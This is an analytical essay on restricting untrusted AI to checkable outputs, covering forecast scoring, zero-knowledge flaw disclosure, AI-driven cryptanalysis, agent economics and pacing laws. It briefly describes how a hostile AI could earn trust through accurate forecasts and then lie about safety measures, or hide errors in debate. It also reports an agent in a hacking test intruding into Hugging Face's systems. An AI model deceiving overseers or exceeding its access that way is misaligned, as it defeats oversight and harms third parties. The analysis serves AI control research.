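People can get some assurance about work that proofs cannot certify. The most developed method is to score forecasts. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives an event probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance is 70 per cent, reporting 70 per cent gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, whereas exaggerating to 90 per cent gives 0.25. Forecasters always minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and over hundreds of questions the scores show who forecasts well.

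A forecast given as a whole-number percentage carries less than seven bits, which leaves an untrusted AI little room for hidden messages. But the AI's track record covers only questions that have already been resolved. A hostile AI could earn trust by forecasting a thousand elections and harvests accurately, then lie about whether a particular safety measure will work. People could hide the important question among ordinary ones, but a capable AI might well recognise it.

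Replication is another substitute. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes using AI to rerun the calculations behind economics articles from their published data and code. Across 4,452 packages of data and code, the AI flagged discrepancies with 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 496 articles, it also found a way to do a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. Few journals could have paid people to do this. But a discrepancy may be as minor as a miscopied digit, and an article's conclusion can be wrong even when all its numbers match. A replication of GPT-6 Astra's experiment with the same token budget would have found the same silent runs, and no one would have learned anything from it without asking why they were silent.

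The last method is to break a question into steps and check as many as possible. Suppose the case for signing a treaty has 20 independent steps, all of which must be right, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The whole case then has a 36 per cent chance of being right. If 15 steps are calculations that AI can prove, that chance rises to 77 per cent. But the remaining five are likely to be the weakest, such as whether a rival will cheat and whether voters will accept the cost. If each of those has an 80 per cent chance, proving the 15 calculations raises the chance that the whole case is right from 15 per cent to 33 per cent.

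Somebody also has to choose the steps. In 2020, while studying debates as a way to supervise AI, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that an honest expert couldn't point to the faulty step, even knowing the argument was wrong. Unlike formal proofs, the five judgments about rivals and voters have this weakness, and an AI that wanted the treaty to fail would put its error in them.

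## Harmful outputs that pass verification

A proof checker only tests whether an output meets its specification, so it will accept a correct program for spying on dissidents as readily as a correct sorting routine. The AI may be entirely honest in such a case, because the harm comes from the person who wrote the specification. Limiting how many answers the AI can choose between therefore doesn't help. People who use a proof-only AI have to decide for themselves whether anyone should build a particular program or whether a treaty is wise, because no certificate covers those questions.

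### Specifying the job and specifying the harm

A *functional specification* states what an output must do, and a *safety specification* states what harm it must not cause. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests writing them separately and treating the result as a *reach-avoid* problem, in which a system must reach a goal without entering any forbidden state. A delivery drone's goal might be to hover over the customer's garden, and the forbidden states might be all those within five metres of a person. A drone that never takes off meets only the safety specification, while one that takes the shortest route to the garden through a crowd meets only the functional one.

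Engineers can write this safety specification because a collision hurts people no matter who owns the drone. Many other outputs are harmful only when certain people use them. Suppose an app reports a phone's location every minute. A mountain rescue team might install it on its members' phones, and a stalker might secretly install it on a former partner's. The app does the same thing on both phones, so any condition on its behaviour holds for both or fails for both.

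A clause could require the phone to display a notice whenever it sends a report. Engineers could prove that the app does this, and the notice would make secret tracking harder. But it would also warn a thief that the owner was tracking the phone, and a stalker could order an app without the clause. A proof can establish that somebody pressed "agree", but not that the phone's owner did so freely. Ammann accepts a similar limit when she says her approach doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

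### Surveillance, weapons and code-breaking

A secret police force could order a program that copies every message on a phone, with a proof that the program never crashes or loses a message. A backup program should have the same properties, so a reviewer who saw only the specification couldn't tell which one the customer wanted. Software for breaking into computers is easier to recognise if the specification names somebody else's system, but companies also hire testers to attack their own systems.

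A verified weapon can cause harm by working as intended. The certificate that a drone will stay within 4 metres of a line is equally valid if the line leads to a target. A safety specification can still do some good. For example, it can prevent a weapon from firing outside a marked area, although no proof can establish that the people inside are lawful targets. This restriction protects people outside the area, but it might also make commanders more willing to use the weapon inside it.

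Attacks on encryption can have very short specifications. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a published number. Finding that 3,599 is 59 × 61 takes some work, but anyone can check it with one multiplication. If a proof-only AI could factor the numbers of more than 600 digits that protect real messages, its outputs would pass any checker and let whoever held them read those messages. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately, rests on mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn.

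Not every surprising algorithm is dangerous. The new method for 3-SAT is far too slow to help an attacker. The unpublished weaknesses in current encryption may be more useful, but Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, whose researchers found them, said in a joint statement on 5 December that the public was in no immediate danger.

### Proving that a flaw exists without revealing it

Claude's proofs about the OSS-Fuzz libraries cover every permitted input x and establish that none of them makes a program P fail. A flaw is an exception to that claim:

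there is an x such that P fails on x.

The simplest certificate for a software flaw is an input that triggers it, since anyone can run the program on that input and watch it fail. The same input also gives an attacker a starting point for an exploit.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for someone who finds a flaw in important software. Telling the public at once endangers the software's users, but telling only the company that makes it lets the company ignore the problem and leaves users unaware that they are at risk. The finder can avoid both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, the method that convinced the colour-blind friend without revealing which ball was red, by proving that an x exists while keeping x secret.

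The finder and the other side first agree on the program, a definition of failure and a maximum number of steps. Software then turns the claim into a huge circuit of simple arithmetic operations. The circuit accepts an input only if every step of the run follows the processor's rules and a failure occurs within the step limit. The finder enters the secret input, and the two computers exchange a long series of messages. By the end, the other side knows that the circuit accepted an input but not what the input was. A finder without a working input would have almost no chance of passing.

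Cuéllar and colleagues tried this on known flaws in older versions of three programs:

| Program | What it does | Steps in the run | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Converts pictures for a games console | 5,000 | Under 4 minutes |
| FFmpeg | Processes video | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| OpenSSL | Encrypts web traffic | 1.3 million | About 37 hours |

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let strangers read passwords and keys from a server's memory until engineers fixed it in 2014. To define a leak, the researchers marked one user's password as secret and required a proof that the password reached another user's connection. Anyone relying on the proof has to read those markings and decide whether they describe a real leak. The proof reveals a few facts, such as a limit on the length of the malicious request, but not which part of OpenSSL is at fault.

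This could strengthen *coordinated disclosure*, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes as reporting a flaw privately, then publishing it after allowing time for fixes. During that time, the finder could show the proof to customers or a regulator, so the company could no longer deny the problem. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) proposes a similar use for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. A researcher could prove that a hidden series of transactions drains an account, and claim a reward before anyone could copy the theft. But a criminal could use the same kind of proof to convince a buyer or a blackmail victim that an attack works.

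### What happened when Google tried it

In March 2026, Google's researchers estimated that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits), about a twentieth of the previous requirement. Google published the estimate but withheld the quantum circuits behind it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that owners of cryptocurrency needed to know how urgently to act, but an unsupported claim could cause a panic. Google consulted the US government and released zero-knowledge proofs that circuits of the stated size exist.

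Two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of an even better circuit. Google's proof established that a program had tested a secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations. The program had bugs, one of which let Trail of Bits hide the most resource-intensive operations from the count. The forged proof reported zero such operations, compared with at least 2.1 million in Google's. It correctly proved that the program had produced that count, but the count was wrong. Google fixed the program, and its own results were unaffected. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to compilers, programming languages and proof systems.

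Those systems have flaws as well. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 new ones in zero-knowledge virtual machines, which people use to prove what a program did. The researchers disclosed all 14 privately, and the maintainers fixed them before the paper was submitted.

Google's secret lasted about two months, until the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that need similar resources. He had worked out the main ideas from papers that Google's team had already released. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, congratulates him in Gidney (2026), *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney concludes that "we should just publish openly" and gives three reasons to expect other such secrets to fail. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution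 exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

His reasons apply less to an ordinary software flaw. A company can often fix one in days or weeks, so keeping it secret for two months may allow enough time, whereas replacing the encryption in every bank and phone takes years.

### Better tools or only cheaper ones

Most criminals don't need reliable tools. Someone who attacks a million computers can make money even if the program fails on most of them, and would gain more from a cheaper program than from one proven to work. An unrestricted AI can already write attack software without a proof, and adding one would usually increase the cost.

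Reliability matters more when an operation has many steps and the attacker gets only one chance. If each of ten independent steps works 90 per cent of the time, the operation succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 99 per cent brings that to 90 per cent. Verification could therefore help a state's intelligence service or a weapons maker more than an ordinary gang. It would also remove some of the mistakes that let victims recover. Victims of ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, have sometimes recovered their data because the criminals made errors in the encryption.

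Attackers also face a specification gap. A proof that an attack works has to assume something about the target's computers, which the attacker usually can't inspect. The owner can inspect them, so a proof is generally more useful to the owner.

If a program's owner and an attacker can both request verified outputs, the result depends on what they request. The owner wants proof that no input causes a failure, and the attacker wants an input that does. For a given program and definition of failure, only one of these can exist. The owner can fix a flaw and try again, but the attacker may exploit it first. A water company with no engineers to spare could gain much less from the AI than an intelligence service with the same legal right to use it.

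Encryption puts defenders in a worse position. An attacker can ask an AI for a fast method of breaking a cipher and check that it works. The defender would like a proof that no fast method exists, but for public-key encryption such a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. If someone finds a fast method, the defender has to switch to a different cipher.

### Safety clauses and review of requests

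One remedy is to add standard safety clauses to every specification, such as a ban on reading other users' files or contacting any computer not on a list. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that people should ideally settle such limits through public deliberation, and that anyone can audit a written specification. But antivirus software has to read other programs' files, and a web browser has to contact computers that nobody listed in advance. Somebody has to decide on exceptions, which takes the judgment that the clause was meant to replace.

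Reviewers could instead examine each request. A formal specification helps because it defines exactly what the customer will receive. However, reviewers can't tell from it how the customer will use the result, and a customer can divide a suspicious request into harmless-looking theorems. Reviewing also takes a lot of work and can block many legitimate requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones but wrongly stop 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, they would stop 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so more than 95 per cent of the requests they stopped would be harmless.

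People couldn't rely on the AI itself to refuse harmful requests, because the proof-only restriction is meant for an AI whose judgment nobody trusts. Commercial models do often refuse such requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

In mathematics, reviewers may not know whether a question is dangerous until they see the answer. A rule against asking how hard lattice problems are would have prevented Anthropic's new quantum attack, but also its results supporting lattice encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography in this way makes it stronger.

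### How laboratories released sensitive results

Releasing results in stages gives people time to prepare, but someone has to choose who learns what and when. Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Several of those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. The group advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption and warned that researchers would probably improve the attack soon.

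Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses they found in current encryption to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. On 2 December, the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", without identifying it. People online speculated that major forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks left (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

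This doesn't show that Anthropic should have published everything. The lattice attack was safe to publish because nobody could use it, but the other findings may not be safe to publish. Still, the December announcement had two of the disadvantages Gidney describes, attracting attention and confirming that there was something to find. Unlike Google's proofs, it gave outsiders nothing to check. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recommends briefing independent cryptographers and allowing them to speak publicly.

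Secrecy also has to last long enough to be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. Wheatley cites estimates that the best Chinese models are about 90 days behind the American ones. If a rival can repeat the discoveries that soon, it may do so before the replacement is complete. Theft could shorten the delay further, and intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, according to an Axios article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

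### Who may ask

The NSA is considering limits on who can use AI for code-breaking work, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, restrict what commercial users can do, and let the agency see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

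A clearance is evidence about a person, so someone still has to judge each project. Wheatley recounts that experts who spoke to Reuters doubted the plan would work. The companies employ researchers from many countries, some of whom could lose access to work they wrote, and the rules wouldn't apply to laboratories abroad. The US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and failed.

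The NSA both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" making its decisions. An agency that reads other countries' messages can exploit a weakness for as long as the weakness stays secret, so the officials who see it first would have a reason to delay warning everyone else.

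## Whether AI restricted to checkable outputs could compete with unrestricted AI

Limiting who may ask an AI to break codes achieves little if a laboratory abroad will answer the same questions. The proof-only restriction can be undermined in the same way by developers who don't follow it, and how much this matters depends on which systems the restriction covers. A *universal restriction* would confine all powerful AI to certified outputs, while a *selective restriction* would confine only the most capable or least trusted systems and leave ordinary AI unrestricted.

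### What each version has to achieve

A universal restriction would make the world safer mainly by preventing anyone from running unrestricted AI. Certified software then wouldn't have to withstand unrestricted AI, and certified outputs would only have to be valuable enough for people to give up everything else AI can do. ARIA's original plan took this approach, and Dalrymple hoped that restricted AI would deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.

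If only some AI is restricted, hostile or badly controlled AI can still appear elsewhere, so the certified outputs themselves have to provide the protection. The confined system also has to certify something that ordinary AI can't yet certify. Claude, which was not confined in this way, wrote 180 million lines of proof about open-source libraries. Suppose a confined model could verify a water company's gateway in January, and ordinary models could not do so until April. Using the confined model would protect the company three months earlier, which could be decisive if an attack came in February but would otherwise make little difference.

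### What people use AI for in late 2026

AI companies now compete to sell agents that act for their users. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots agents, previously limited to a $100 plan, to people paying $20 a month. It also extended them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and buy things through accounts its user connects. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots compete with Meta's popular Muse assistant and a similar agent from the startup Instinct (Forlini, 2026).

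OpenAI tests its agents on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. A certificate could prove that a grocery order costs less than £60 and contains nothing the shop labels as containing nuts, but not that the customer will enjoy the meal. Nobody has a formal specification for a tactful email to the shop about a missing item. A company that offered only outputs it could certify would probably lose customers to one that also offered outputs it couldn't.

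Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI revenue comes from work that could carry a certificate. The nearest figure is coding's share of use, which was 35 per cent on Anthropic's Claude.ai in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. This is a loose upper limit for software, since in many of those conversations users ask for an explanation or for code whose purpose nobody has specified precisely. The figure also leaves out mathematics, and Claude's users may code more than other people do. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a tool that labels what each conversation produced, which could separate code from advice but wouldn't show how much of the code has a usable specification.

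If a third of the coding could carry a certificate, about 12 per cent of AI use could be certified. This share happens to match the top of Dalrymple's estimate that problems with a single correct answer account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Use and GDP are both poor measures of AI's value, but neither figure suggests that certified work is too small to meet ARIA's 5 per cent target. The greater difficulty is that a company that kept to the restriction would give up the other 88 per cent of use, which its competitors could still serve.

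### Why tools become agents

Hatfield-Dodds's point that a short loop turns a tool into an agent has an older and more general form. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed building powerful AI as a tool, like Google Maps, that works out the best action and displays it, rather than as an agent that carries it out. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will be both more economically competitive and more intelligent than tools.

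The economic argument is that waiting for a person to approve each decision slows an AI down, which is a particular disadvantage in fast work such as automated trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, the players at first improved on the programs' choices. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

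The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at and what to try next. For example, a trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

Much of Gwern's argument doesn't apply to the proof-only restriction, which limits what an AI can output but not how it works internally. Claude's agents chose which intermediate statements to attempt and changed course when they failed. They could do this in a sealed computer because a proof attempt needs nothing from outside, and a program could check the result without waiting for a person. The argument is much stronger for work such as chemistry or marketing, where an AI has to act on the world to learn from it. A restricted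 AI would still be slowed down by waiting for people to write specifications and decide what to install.

Gwern's claim that an agent does at least as well as a tool also assumes that the agent uses its freedom as its owner wants. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* describes a case in summer 2026 in which an agent didn't. During a test of hacking ability, a system running OpenAI's models used a security loophole to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

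This did not stop the spread of agents. OpenAI announced Dots that September, less than a day after it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra. Businesses were already handing whole tasks to AI. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77 per cent of business use through its programming interface involved automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

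Language models were originally closer to tools than to agents, since developers trained them to predict text. Some researchers expected these models to keep supplying most of the intelligence, with agents as a thin layer on top. They were partly right, but companies added the layer as soon as it was useful. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the reason that users want agents, so building them makes business sense. The main obstacle was the cost of the large amount of computing agents need, and that cost is falling. According to Forlini, OpenAI says that its new GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more difficult everyday tasks.

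Companies are very unlikely to adopt a universal restriction voluntarily. To impose one, governments would have to take away products that people already use and pay for, in every country able to build them. ARIA retreated from its gatekeeper plan in response to the same conditions.

### Confining only the best models

Laboratories already restrict who can use their most capable models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back altogether. The proof-only restriction instead limits what a model can output, which matters if even authorised users might be deceived. For example, an engineer at one of Anthropic's selected organisations could ask Mythos for advice in English and act on a misleading answer.

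The closest example of a selective restriction is how some AI-generated mathematics has been released to the public. According to Tech Policy Press, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems and produced proofs that anyone can download and check within minutes. Outsiders could use these results without having access to the model or trusting it. But OpenAI's staff, who would be an obvious target for a deceptive model, lacked this protection because they could still read the model's explanations and use its other work.

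A developer could earn money from a confined model by selling verified software. But it could not use the model for its own research, so a rival that used its best model freely would probably improve faster. A temporary restriction would put the developer at less of a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

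Such a rule leaves the new model free to do other work. During the waiting period, its developer could have it verify power-grid software or the code that isolates customers from one another in a data centre, and accept only certified results. This would add little burden beyond the delay, which the developer had already accepted. It would also let people use the model before they had decided whether to trust it.

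### What laws and company policies require

Amodei's other principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and wider powers to control the pace of development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that take a similar approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

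The US government reviews some models before release under a voluntary arrangement that President Trump established in June, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). ARI (2026) told Senate leaders in September that a coalition of advocacy groups wants compulsory standards and independent audits instead. These approaches all rely on people to test models and judge the results, and none requires an AI's outputs to come with proofs.

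Cybersecurity rules also still focus on patching. A directive that took effect in June gives US civilian agencies three days to fix the most serious flaws that AI can exploit, according to Tech Jack Solutions. In the earlier example of a system with 100 newly discovered flaws a year, fixing each in three days instead of 14 would still leave at least one flaw open 56 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent.

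The SAFE AI Act could lead to proofs indirectly. It would require models to meet government standards, and a regulator might decide that AI-written code for power stations needs a certificate. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company facing such claims might pay for a proof that its agent can't contact computers outside an approved list. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei favours liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a proof could help a company show that it had taken care. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think that liability is not enough without regulation.

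### Whether a delay would leave enough time

A verified defence protects nobody until someone installs it, so the defences have to be in place before the AI they are meant to withstand. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time Amodei's measures would provide. His group, the AI Futures Project, models when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work. These are its median estimates of the delay:

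| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. The estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every model improvement. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Because its other research continues, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model.

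One cycle of building and attacking in ARIA's cybersecurity programme lasts about two months. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took about three and a half months to verify a small teaching operating system. Many teams working at the same time might produce a useful collection of verified components in a few months if enough experts were available.

Installing verified gateways would take longer than building them. Suppose a water company needs six months to specify a new gateway, two months to have AI build and verify it, and 18 months to install it at every site during planned shutdowns. Instant proofs would save at most two months, and a five-month delay in AI progress would cover less than a fifth of the 26-month job. These figures are invented, but any project that depends on planned shutdowns will have the same problem.

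A pause in AI progress would help defenders more now than it would have a few years ago. In 2023, they had no model that could verify an operating system. If AI stopped improving today, they could keep using the models that produced the proofs of 2026, and the attackers' models wouldn't improve either. A pause of several years could therefore give even slow organisations time to replace their most exposed software.

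Lifland thinks the world needs a slowdown of that length anyway, because he doubts researchers will know how to make superintelligent AI safe within a year or two. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. If Amodei gets the legislation he wants and nothing more, people building verified defences will probably gain months rather than years.

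Their own timetables leave little time. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come from other people after that. Irving's predictions about Linux and the main C compilers are also for the end of 2027. Some current projects are far smaller. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify the part of Linux's WireGuard software that sets up encrypted connections, which is about 1,200 lines, or 0.003 per cent of Linux's code. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028.

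Amodei writes that AI can't yet build its own successors without people, but may be able to "in the near future". If that happens in 2027, verified software will protect at most a few important components, and nearly everything else will still depend on patches. If it takes until the early 2030s, defenders could have several years to install what the current programmes produce.
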